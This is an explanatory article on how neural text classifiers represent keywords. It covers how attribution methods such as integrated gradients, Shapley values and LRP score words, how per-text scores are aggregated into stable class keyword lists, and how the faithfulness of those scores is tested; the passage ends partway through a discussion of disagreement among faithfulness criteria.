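# What Keywords Mean to a Neural Text Classifier: Attribution Scores and Internal Representations

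## How a text classifier turns words into a decision

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one or more of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review, or "sports" or "business" for a news article. Many classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's millions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits examples that people have labelled. Researchers can then extract the network's keywords, the words that count heavily toward a class across many texts. A list of keywords shows which words the classifier relies on, but not how the network represents them. If "refund" ranks high for negative reviews, the network may represent it as a sign of anger, as shopping vocabulary, or merely as a string of letters that often appeared with one-star ratings.

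Classifiers of this kind already affect people. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors of machine-written text that institutions use on student essays, peer reviews and job applications, often without giving users any way to inspect or contest the result. Classifiers also screen what people type to chatbots. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) presents a classifier that flags Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm.

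### One weight per word

Keywords are easiest to interpret in a bag-of-words classifier, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. Training gives every word a weight, and a text's score is the sum of its words' weights. Suppose a product review classifier has learned +2 for "great", −1.5 for "refund" and 0 for every other word, and labels a review positive if its score is above zero. "Great phone, no need for a refund" scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. "It took great effort to get a refund" also scores 0.5, so the classifier labels both reviews positive.

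The only thing this model stores about "great" is its weight of +2, which means that each occurrence of the word raises the score by 2. *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing* (2026) lists this transparency as a strength of bag-of-words, and the lack of any model of how words combine as one of its weaknesses.

Practical versions often replace the plain count with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies the count by log(N / (DF + 1)), where N is the number of texts in the collection and DF is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 reviews, of which 999 contain "great" and 99 contain "refund", the factor is about 2.3 for "great" and 4.6 for "refund", so one occurrence of "refund" gets twice the value of one occurrence of "great". Each word's factor stays the same for every new text. A designer can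 also add pairs of neighbouring words, which gives "not great" its own weight, but the pair is just another entry in the list.

### From tokens to class scores

A neural classifier begins with the same text and ends with the same sort of score. Several layers of computation lie in between.

First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. "Refundable" might become "refund" and "able". Many systems cap the length of the input, and words past the limit cannot affect the decision. The limit is 512 tokens in *Beyond Content* (2026), a study of Reddit posts by trolls and ordinary users, and 256 for the fine-tuned model in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026).

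The network then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn et al., 2016) compared neural and bag-of-words classifiers on posts from twenty internet newsgroups. The neural classifier used embeddings with 300 numbers per word from word2vec, a model that learns to predict words from their neighbours and so gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar surroundings. The network could therefore respond to "weightlessness" as a word about space even though the word was absent from the posts it was trained on, while the bag-of-words classifier had no entry for the word and ignored it.

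At this stage, "great" has the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) notes that neither fixed embeddings like these nor TF-IDF can use context to distinguish a word's senses.

Hidden states, the vectors that a network computes between its input and its output, add information about a token's context. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) examines a news classifier in which each token has a hidden state of 768 numbers at the chosen layer. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers beforehand. Training only adjusts the parameters so that the final decision is correct more often. How neighbouring words affect a hidden state depends on the type of network.

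A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors, called filters, along the text. In the best model of Arras and colleagues, a filter covers two adjacent words, multiplies their 600 embedding numbers by 600 learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The network then keeps only the highest value in the document for each of its 800 filters, which reduces the document to 800 numbers. This step is called max-pooling. A filter of this width can respond to "not great" as a unit but cannot connect "great" with a "not" five words earlier.

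A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and updates a hidden state at each one. At step t it combines the embedding x(t) of the current token with the previous state, h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), so the state at "great" depends on every word before it. In practice, the influence of early words tends to fade. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design, counters this with learned gates that control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step. Many classifiers add a second pass from right to left to include the words that follow.

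A transformer connects tokens directly at any distance. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the other tokens, known as attention, and uses them to mix information from those tokens into the token's next hidden state. BERT, the language model used in the news classifier, draws on words both before and after each token, whereas the models behind most chatbots draw only on earlier words. Each layer repeats this operation, and the Polish encoder that Górski and colleagues use has twelve layers. Developers usually start with a transformer trained on a large body of unlabelled text and train it further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (2022), a comparative review, recommends fine-tuned language models wherever there is enough training data.

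The last step resembles bag-of-words. The network condenses its hidden states into one vector for the whole text. A convolutional network uses the highest value from each filter, and a recurrent one often uses its final state. Many transformers use the hidden state of a special marker at the start of the text, a vector of 1,024 numbers in *Beyond Content*. For each class, the network multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the products to get the class score. The Polish safety classifier has 768 × 5 = 3,840 of these weights, out of 124 million parameters. A reader can look up any of them, as with the +2 for "great", but each applies to a position in the hidden vector rather than to a particular word.

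A function called softmax converts class scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. With invented scores for the four topics of the news classifier:

| Class | Class score | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.5 | 1.65 | 6% |
| Sports | 3.0 | 20.09 | 79% |
| Business | 1.0 | 2.72 | 11% |
| Sci/Tech | 0.0 | 1.00 | 4% |

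Softmax suits mutually exclusive classes. A message can be both hateful and vulgar, so Górski and colleagues give each of their five categories its own probability and threshold.

### Why "great" no longer has a weight

The bag-of-words classifier adds 2 for "great" whether it appears in "great service", "a great deal of trouble" or "not great". In a transformer, the token starts from the same embedding in each phrase, but the first layer mixes in information from "service", "deal" or "not", so the hidden states diverge. If someone deleted "great" from each review, the score for "positive" might fall by 1.8 in the first and barely move in the second. In the third it might rise, because "not" alone is less negative than "not great". The network stores no single number that could serve as the weight of "great". Its average effect over a thousand reviews depends on those reviews as well as the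 network, so another thousand could give a different figure.

Dugan and colleagues found a pattern in the hidden states of a detector for machine-written peer reviews that responds to "see" when the word directs the reader elsewhere, as in "see Section 3". The pattern occurred in 42,744 human-written texts and only 755 machine-written ones, and it pushed the decision towards "human". A keyword list would show only the word "see", so a reader could not tell that it may affect the decision quite differently in "I see no reason". The description of the pattern may be inexact, because a language model wrote it after inspecting sample texts. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues found that about half of the descriptions they examined were near perfect and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

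Distant words can have the same effect as neighbouring ones. Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool that shows which snippets of news articles set off a particular internal pattern, and tested it with five doctoral students. They note that a snippet may not set off the pattern when a user pastes it in alone, because words elsewhere in the article had contributed.

### How much the context contributes

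For some tasks, a neural network is barely more accurate than a bag-of-words classifier. On the 20 Newsgroups dataset, the bag-of-words classifier of Arras and colleagues reached 80.10% accuracy and their best convolutional network reached 80.19%. A version of the network whose filters each covered a single word, without its neighbours, reached 79.79%. Knowing which words occur in a post is apparently almost enough to identify its topic.

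The gap is wider for sentiment. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares classifiers trained on 500 labelled texts by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A TF-IDF classifier scored 0.710, while small classifiers that used the hidden states of two language models as input scored 0.958 and 0.975. For toxicity the scores were closer, at 0.836 for TF-IDF and 0.896 and 0.912 for the other two. Part of the sentiment gap comes from expressions such as "not bad", whose words suggest the wrong sentiment when counted separately. But the language models had also already been trained on vast amounts of other text, an advantage unrelated to word order, so context cannot explain the whole gap.

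A network that can use context does not necessarily do so. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a fine-tuned transformer with 67 million parameters sorted purchase records into categories. On one dataset, it was right 54.0% of the time on descriptions that repeated earlier text and 29.6% on new ones. Much of its success seems to rest on familiar strings, as a bag-of-words classifier's does. The architecture alone therefore does not show whether the hidden state at "refund" represents anything more than the word itself.

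### Three questions in one word

Asking what a keyword "means" to a classifier combines three separate questions. One is how people use the word, which doesn't depend on any classifier. English speakers, for example, use "see" for perceiving, understanding and sending a reader to another page.

Another question is how far this occurrence of "see" moved the class score. The answer is an attribution score, which measures how much one word of a text contributed to the classifier's output. There are several ways to compute it, and collecting the scores over many texts yields the keywords. An attribution score's faithfulness is the degree to which it agrees with what the model does, whether or not people find it plausible. If a method gives "see" a large score for "human" but the model's output doesn't depend on the word, the score is unfaithful, even if every reviewer would have picked the same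 word.

When the detector processes "see", its hidden state might stand for the word as a string, for the act of pointing elsewhere, or for an informal style that human reviewers share. An internal representation is a hidden state, or part of one, that stands for some property of the input and that the network uses as such. Information that is present in a hidden state but plays no part in the decision is not a representation in this sense. Showing that the network uses a hidden state in this way takes separate evidence. Many researchers use the term more broadly. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, uses "representations" for the vectors inside a network in general.

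Internal states that stand for different things can produce the same attribution score. For example, a state that stands for pointing elsewhere and one that stands for informal style could each push a review towards "human" by the same amount. Dugan and colleagues make a related complaint that earlier explanations of AI-text detectors scored the importance of tokens without explaining why a particular token was predictive.

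## How word scores are computed and collected into keyword lists

Attribution methods divide one number among the words of a text, usually the class score before softmax turns it into a probability. Dividing the probability instead can give a different result. The invented news article from earlier has a Sports score of 3.0 and a Sports probability of 79%. If deleting a word raised the Business score from 1.0 to 2.0 and changed no other score, the Sports probability would fall to 67% while the Sports score stayed at 3.0. The word would therefore count as support for Sports only when measured by probability.

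The methods differ mainly in how they treat a word as absent and in what they do when words act together. A text of two words is enough to compare them. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a score of 0 to an empty text, 1 to "good", 0 to "not" and −1 to "not good". A very small network can produce these scores. Its inputs are g for "good" and n for "not", each equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. It has two hidden units:

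h1 = max(0, g)

h2 = max(0, g + n − 1)

The class score is h1 − 2 × h2. The second unit, h2, is zero unless both words are present, in which case it changes the +1 for "good" to −1.

### Removing a word

The simplest method deletes one word, runs the classifier again and records the difference:

φ(i) = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here f is the class score, x is the text and φ(i) is the attribution score of word i. In "not good", deleting "good" moves the class score from −1 to 0, so "good" gets −1. Deleting "not" moves it from −1 to 1, so "not" gets −2. The two attributions add up to −3, although the text's class score is only 1 lower than an empty text's. Deleting either word removes the effect of the combination, so both attributions include that effect in full.

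Redundant words cause the opposite error. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either one would be enough for the top score, deleting just one changes nothing, so both get an attribution score of 0.

There are several ways to remove a word. Deleting it can leave a fragment, such as "not" alone, unlike anything in the training data. Replacing it with a placeholder such as BERT's mask token keeps the other words in position, but the token may never have appeared in the fine-tuning data. A third option is to fill the gap with words likely to occur there and average the results, which requires a second model to supply the words. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the main scoring methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that a classifier can only extrapolate on unnatural inputs. Part of any drop in the score may therefore come from the altered text being unnatural.

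### Gradient times input

A gradient tells how fast the class score changes when someone nudges one input number and holds the others still. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the input itself:

φ(i) = x(i) × ∂f/∂x(i)

When both words are present in the small network, a slight increase in g raises h1 and h2 by the same amount, so the score changes at a rate of 1 − 2 = −1. Increasing n raises only h2, so the score changes at a rate of −2. Multiplying each rate by its input, which is 1, gives "good" −1 and "not" −2, the same scores as under removal. In a real classifier, the method multiplies each number in a word's embedding by its own gradient and adds up the products to get one score for the word.

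The computation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the text is. Its weakness is that it measures the slope only at the text itself. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply from 0 and then levels off. At x = 1 it has reached about 0.993, but its slope there is only 0.034, so gradient times input gives the feature a score of 0.034. Similarly, in a review with ten enthusiastic words, the class score may have levelled off near its maximum, so that a small change to any one word hardly moves it.

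### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, measures the slope all the way from a neutral starting point to the text. The starting point x′ is the baseline. The formula is

φ(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. In practice a program picks between 20 and 300 points along the straight line from x′ to x, computes the gradient at each point, takes the average and multiplies it by the distance from the baseline. For the levelling-off function, with a baseline of 0, this recovers the full 0.993.

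If the baseline for the small network is the empty text, g and n rise together from 0 to 1. During the first half of the path, h2 is zero and the gradients are 1 for "good" and 0 for "not". During the second half, they are −1 and −2. The averages are therefore 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". They add up to −1, which is the network's output for the text minus its output for the baseline. This equality, called completeness, always holds for integrated gradients, apart from small errors caused by using a limited number of points.

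A different baseline gives different scores. If the path starts from "good" instead of the empty text, only n changes, so "good" gets 0 and "not" gets −2. Both results are correct, because the first divides the difference between "not good" and the empty text, and the second divides the difference between "not good" and "good".

No text is neutral the way silence is for a sound recording, so researchers substitute a vector of zeros, the embedding of a placeholder token, or an average over many texts. The straight line is also a problem, because the points between a placeholder's embedding and the embedding of "good" usually correspond to no word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes two variants that address these problems. Discretized integrated gradients replaces the straight line with a path better suited to the discrete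 set of word embeddings. Sequential integrated gradients gives each word its own baseline, in which a mask token replaces that word and the rest of the text is unchanged. Completeness then makes the word's score, before any rescaling, equal to the change that masking the word would cause. This variant therefore amounts to removal, and for "not good" it would give −1 and −2.

Integrated gradients also often gives high scores to tokens that nobody would call keywords. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) found that punctuation made up roughly 10% of the four highest-scoring tokens, on average, under integrated gradients and gradient times input. Both methods differed systematically from other methods and from human annotators in how often they picked punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the"). Earlier work on question answering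 had found a punctuation share of 40% for integrated gradients, so the share may depend on the task.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a text classifier, the players are the words in the text and the winnings are the class score. For every set S of words, the method needs the class score v(S) that the classifier gives when only those words are present. It adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the score that each word causes.

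"Not good" has two orders:

| Order of arrival | Change from "good" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | 0 → 1, so +1 | 1 → −1, so −2 |
| "not", then "good" | 0 → −1, so −1 | 0 → 0, so 0 |
| Average | 0 | −1 |

"Good" therefore gets 0 and "not" gets −1. Yet the network would not reach −1 without "good", since "not" alone scores 0. The 0 for "good" is the average of two opposite effects, +1 when it stands alone and −1 when it follows "not". If the text were "not good the" and the network ignored "the", "the" would also get 0. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show whether the network ignores a word or the word's effect reverses with its context.

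For a text of d words, the general formula is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the words in S arrive before word i when the order is random. Removal uses only one of these terms, the one in which word i arrives last. By averaging over all of them, Shapley values avoid the double charge in "not good", and they also split the credit between "superb" and "excellent" equally instead of giving both nothing.

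Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation. A text of 20 words has 2^20 = 1,048,576 sets of words, and Sarpong and Commey call exact calculation generally infeasible for longer texts. One way to approximate the values is to sample random orders for adding the words. Another is KernelSHAP, which runs the classifier on a sample of sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, with one coefficient per word. It gives more weight to sets that are nearly empty or nearly complete. With four words, a set of one or three words has a weight of 0.25 and a set of two has 0.125. LIME, an older method, fits the same kind of regression but weights altered texts by their similarity to the original, so its coefficients generally differ from Shapley values.

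The value v(S) also depends on what happens to the absent words. If a placeholder replaces them, v for "not" is the score of "not" followed by the placeholder. If likely words replace them, v is the average score over texts such as "not bad", "not good" and "not yet". Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are statistically independent, which neighbouring words in a sentence never are.

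### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit k hands its share, called relevance, to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R(i←k) = z(i,k) / Σ z(j,k) × R(k)

Here z(i,k) is the value of unit i times the weight that connects it to unit k, and the sum covers all units j that feed unit k. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the words' scores add up to the class score. Arras and colleagues add a constant of 0.01 to keep the denominator away from zero.

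In the small network, h1 contributes 1 to the output of −1 and h2 contributes −2, so their relevances are 1 and −2. All of h1's relevance goes to "good". The relevance of h2 is harder to divide because the unit computes g + n − 1, and the constant −1 comes from neither word. Arras and colleagues spread such constants evenly over the inputs. Each word's contribution to h2 is then 0.5, so each gets −1, and the final scores are 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". If the constant has its own share instead, each word gets −2 from h2, and the final scores are −1 and −2. Gradient times input gives these same scores. One common version of LRP matches gradient times input in networks of this type that have no such constants.

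LRP's rules depend on the network's architecture. In the convolutional network of Arras and colleagues, because of max-pooling, all of a filter's relevance goes to the pair of words that produced its highest value, and a word that belongs to no such pair gets a score of zero. Later versions for transformers add rules for attention. Because LRP calculates scores through a network's internal connections, two networks with identical outputs can produce different scores.

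### What the methods share

For "not good", the results are as follows:

| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of one word | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Gradient times input | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty text | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients from "good" | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Shapley values | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, constant spread over the words | 0 | −1 | −1 |
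| LRP, constant kept separate | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Sarpong and Commey treat methods like these as one family because they all describe a prediction with one coefficient per word:

g(z) = φ(0) + φ(1) × z(1) + … + φ(d) × z(d)

Each z is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ(0) is the score of the baseline. This is a bag-of-words classifier built for a single text. With the Shapley values for "not good" as weights, it gives the right scores for the empty text and the full phrase, but 0 instead of 1 for "good" and −1 instead of 0 for "not". No weights fit all four texts, because the single words require weights of 1 and 0, which add up to 1, not −1.

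Extensions such as the Shapley–Taylor interaction index also score pairs of words. Here they would give 1 to "good", 0 to "not" and −2 to the pair, which reproduces all four class scores. But a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, far too many to read, and context often involves more than two words.

The survey traces the differences within the family to five choices: what score a text has when words are absent, which baseline the method starts from, which path leads from the baseline to the text, which altered texts the method tries, and which rule divides relevance inside the network. Its central claim is that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". When two methods that make different choices disagree about a word, the disagreement mostly reflects those choices rather than the classifier. Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods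 on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### From single texts to keywords

Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues at the University of Turku in Finland developed one procedure for combining such scores from thousands of texts into keywords, described in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (2021). They used 38,760 English web documents that people had sorted into eight registers, or kinds of text, such as how-to guides and interactive discussions. A document could belong to more than one register. The classifier was XLM-R, a transformer pretrained on text in many languages.

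The researchers first randomly split the documents, with about two thirds for training and one third for validation. They fine-tune XLM-R on the training part, starting with a freshly randomized decision layer, and use it to classify the validation part. For each class the model predicts, they compute integrated gradients for every number in every token's embedding and add up the results to get one score per token.

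They then divide all the scores in a document by the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, token scores of 3, 4 and 0 become 0.6, 0.8 and 0. This puts documents on a common scale, whatever the size of their class scores. A word that the tokenizer splits into pieces gets the score of its highest-scoring piece.

The researchers keep the 20 highest-scoring words from each document to which the classifier correctly assigned the class. A word's score for the class is its average score over these documents. They repeat the whole procedure 100 times, with a new split and a new decision layer each time. They keep only words selected in more than 60% of the runs and drop those that occur in five or fewer documents.

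The classifiers varied widely in quality. F1, which combines the share of a class's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its positive decisions that are correct, averaged 65.10% over all decisions and ranged from 26.45% to 82.92% between classes:

| Register | Texts per validation set | Mean F1 | Examples of keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrical | 172 | 82.92% | lyrics, poem, chords |
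| Narrative | 5,775 | 78.70% | afp, reuters, nba |
| Interactive discussion | 876 | 76.23% | question, forum, answer |
| Informational description | 3,399 | 63.36% | abstract, introduction, demographics |
| How-to | 521 | 55.15% | recipe, tutorial, ingredients |
| Opinion | 2,854 | 53.79% | review, blog, psalm |
| Informational persuasion | 531 | 40.94% | isbn, discounts, luxury |
| Spoken | 206 | 26.45% | none |

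No word passed the 60% threshold for Spoken. Rönnqvist and colleagues attribute the unstable performance on this class partly to its small size, but the Lyrical class was even smaller and had the highest F1. Spoken texts may share fewer distinctive words. The procedure also produces fewer keywords for classes that are hard to recognize, because it takes keywords only from correctly classified texts. A run that recognizes almost no Spoken texts therefore adds almost no Spoken keywords.

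The same rule can make a weak classifier look better than it is. Informational persuasion has a coherent list of commercial words even though its F1 is only 40.94%. The list comes only from texts that the classifier labeled correctly, so it doesn't show what caused the errors on the others. Rönnqvist and colleagues mention that one could apply the method to false predictions to study errors.

### Sensible keywords and odd ones

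Most of the published keywords look reasonable. "Recipe" was selected for How-to in all 100 runs, as was "forum" for Interactive discussion. On average, 82 of a register's top 100 keywords appeared in no other register's list, which Rönnqvist and colleagues take as evidence that the keywords distinguish the registers.

But a word that appears in only a few odd documents will also be missing from the other lists. The 15 highest-ranked keywords for Narrative include "1867", which was selected in 92% of the runs and has an average score of 0.3614, between "reuters" (0.3618) and "nba" (0.3587). "Lollies" follows at 0.3519 and was selected in 66% of the runs. "Moscow", selected in 65%, is among the top 15 for Informational description. "1867", "lollies" and "Moscow" have no obvious connection to their registers. The number 1867 could be a year that recurs in historical narratives or part of some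 website's page layout, and readers can't tell which from the list.

The averaging step helps explain why such words rank so high. It averages a word's scores over only the documents where the word was selected, however many there are, so a word with high scores in six short texts can outrank one with moderate scores in thousands.

The stability filter removes two kinds of chance keywords, both of which appear in some runs but not in others. The first kind arises when a few unusual documents land in the same part of the split. The second arises in training, because classifiers that start from different random decision layers can learn to rely on different words.

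All 100 runs, however, draw on the same 38,760 documents. Suppose 30 of these documents come from one website, are all labelled Narrative, and have the same word in their footers. Each split will put about 20 of them in training and 10 in validation. The classifier can learn the footer word from the training pages and use it on the validation pages in every run, so the word will be perfectly stable. But it would not help the classifier label pages from other websites.

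Even very rare words can pass the 60% threshold. If a word occurs in just six documents, the probability that at least one of them lands in the validation part is 1 − 0.67^6, or about 91%. This is well above the threshold, provided that the classifier labels the document correctly and the word makes its top 20. A selection frequency of 66% for "lollies" could therefore come from a handful of texts about sweets. A stricter test would keep all pages from one website on the same side of the split, or repeat the procedure on a separately collected corpus.

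### Earlier lists and later refinements

Rönnqvist and colleagues say their method is the first, to their knowledge, to combine explanations of individual texts into descriptions of classes. Arras and colleagues had already published keyword lists for newsgroup topics in 2016, but they used a single trained model of each type and did not check the lists' stability. For each list, they computed LRP scores for one class on all 7,532 test posts, regardless of topic, and kept the 30 highest-scoring words. Their convolutional network's list for the space newsgroup begins with "spacecraft" (11.0) and "orbit" (10.8). The network's lists also include words that never occurred in the training posts, such as "weightlessness".

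Arras and colleagues traced why several words appear by accident in their bag-of-words classifier's keyword lists. "She" ranks twentieth for medicine because one test post uses it 18 times, an effect that averaging over many posts would have diluted. The space list contains "pat", "henry" and "nicho". "Henry" occurs 201 times in the training posts, 79.1% of them in the space newsgroup, presumably because someone of that name posted there often or was often quoted. "Nicho" occurs in only nine training posts, all about space. Retraining on random splits would probably leave "henry" on the list, since any random two thirds of the posts would show the same imbalance. The convolutional network's lists contain no such names, which suggests that its embeddings made it less dependent on such coincidences, although Arras and colleagues judged this by inspection.

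A follow-up paper, *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022), refined the Turku method under the name SACX. SACX raises the selection threshold to 70% and drops words that contain no letters. The higher threshold would have excluded "lollies" and "moscow" from the earlier lists, and the letter requirement would have excluded "1867". None of the three is among the new top 15 keywords of any register. The follow-up also states the baseline for integrated gradients, which the 2021 paper had not specified. It is a sequence of identical placeholder tokens as long as the text.

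In the new experiments, the ten highest-scoring words for Informational description before filtering were "lollies", "verdant", "especially", "endorsing", "forebears", "equations", "gerald", "colin", "indy" and "exaggerating", with scores between 0.79 and 0.93. Nine of them came from a single run out of 100, and "colin" came from three. The first stable word, "abstract", ranked 45th. To collect 100 stable keywords for a register, the researchers had to go down to rank 22,940 on average. A keyword list from a single trained transformer could therefore be mostly noise.

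Rönnqvist and colleagues compared SACX's keyword lists with those from a support vector machine (SVM), a bag-of-words classifier, and from plain TF-IDF averages for each class. The share of keywords unique to their class was 82.57% for SACX, 91.43% for the SVM and 29.86% for TF-IDF. A second measure compares how often keywords occur in texts of their own class and in other texts, from 0 for no difference to 100% for perfect separation. SACX scored highest on it with 44.27%, followed by TF-IDF with 43.92% and the SVM with 39.94%, but this narrow lead means little because the researchers had tuned SACX's settings on these same measures. The SVM's keywords were also more stable. Its top 100 after filtering had been selected in 92.16% of runs on average, compared with 74.01% for SACX.

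The follow-up separates useful keywords, which distinguish the classes in the given data, from relevant ones, which reflect real characteristics of the class and should hold up in other data. "Henry" is useful for recognizing posts about space but not relevant to the topic. Either kind can be highly stable. For Narrative, SACX selected "zlatan" and "psg" in 98% and 97% of the runs. They presumably refer to the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović and Paris Saint-Germain, the club he played for from 2012 to 2016. The classifier may well rely on these words, but they reflect when the web pages were collected more than how people tell stories. Four weekday names rank among the top 15 keywords for Opinion, perhaps because blogs print the date above each post.

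Proper nouns make up 13.77% of SACX's keywords, compared with 6.34% of the SVM's, and SACX's list has a somewhat smaller share of function words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, than the other two lists. Rönnqvist and colleagues count this as an advantage because corpus linguists generally prefer keywords that indicate content. For learning what a classifier relies on, it is an advantage only if the classifier does rely more on content words. *Class Explanations* (2023), a study of debates in the Swedish parliament, addresses this by separating two kinds of evidence for a class, the presence of subject-specific words and differences in the frequency of common words.

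Keywords with similar meanings do not necessarily share a representation inside the classifier. The 2022 study sorted the corpus vocabulary into 500 clusters of similar words and found that SACX was 1.25 times as likely as the other two methods together to draw its keywords from dense clusters, those whose words lie especially close together. Rönnqvist and colleagues read this as a sign of semantic coherence. However, the study measured similarity with FastText, a separate set of word embeddings chosen because it was independent of the explanation methods. "Recipe" and "ingredients" would share a cluster because people use them in similar contexts, but XLM-R could still respond to each through a different hidden state.

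## Testing whether the scores are faithful to the classifier

Attribution methods can give the same word very different scores. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used four methods to explain how a BERT model fine-tuned for sentiment classified one sentence from a film review. The token "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from one method, the lowest from two others, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on the names of people in the films could not tell from these scores whether the example supported that suspicion.

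Picking the scores that make the most sense to a reader would settle such a dispute on plausibility. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers must keep plausibility separate from faithfulness. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give an example of how far the two can diverge. They trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, which it did correctly 65.7% of the time. When they replaced the questions with empty text, the model kept its original answer for 64.0% of the items. Most readers would find attribution scores near zero for every word of the question absurd, but such scores might be accurate for many of these items.

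Researchers have nevertheless graded attribution methods against human judgements. SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, has sentiment labels for individual words, and several studies counted a method as better if its scores matched those labels. A match is weak evidence that the scores are faithful to the classifier, because a classifier can reach the right answer for reasons no human annotator would give.

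### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Most tests avoid human judgement by changing the text and measuring what happens to the output. Jay DeYoung and colleagues defined two widely used measures of this kind in 2020. Let s(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class for text x, and let R be a set of words that an explanation picks out, such as the five with the highest attribution scores. Then

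Comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the classifier loses confidence without the words. Low sufficiency means that it stays confident when it sees nothing else. (The name is confusing, since a low value indicates that the words suffice.)

The two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. In the following invented example, the classifier gives the full text a probability of 0.90, and two explanations pick out different sets of words, R and S:

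| | Set R | Set S |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after removing the set | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Probability with only the set | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.30 |

S scores better on comprehensiveness, and R scores better on sufficiency. This could happen with a review in which R is one glowing sentence and the other sentences repeat the praise. R is enough for the classifier to make its prediction, but so are the other sentences. S could be words taken from each sentence, one per sentence, which mean little when strung together but whose removal damages the whole review.

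A third measure, infidelity, applies to the scores rather than to a set of words. Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced it in 2019. It treats the scores as predictions of how much the output will fall after a change to the text:

Infidelity(φ) = E[(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Here I is a random change to the text and E is the average over many such changes. If the change deletes words, φ · I is the sum of the deleted words' attribution scores. An infidelity of zero means every prediction was exactly right.

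The result depends on which changes the test makes. In the small network for "not good", removing one word at a time gave scores of −1 for "good" and −2 for "not", while Shapley values gave 0 and −1. If the test deletes single words, the removal scores have an infidelity of 0, the best possible, and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 1. If the test deletes both words at once, the output moves from −1 to 0. The Shapley values add up to −1, which equals the original output minus the new one, so their infidelity is 0. The removal scores add up to −3, which is off by 2, so their infidelity is 2² = 4.

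### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each prefer a different explanation of the same output. Their example has four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the disagreement does not require a word like "not" that reverses the effect of another. Infidelity tests the deletion of one feature at a time, and the other two measures use each explanation's top two features:

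| Attribution scores of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but its top two features alone produce a score of only 1.

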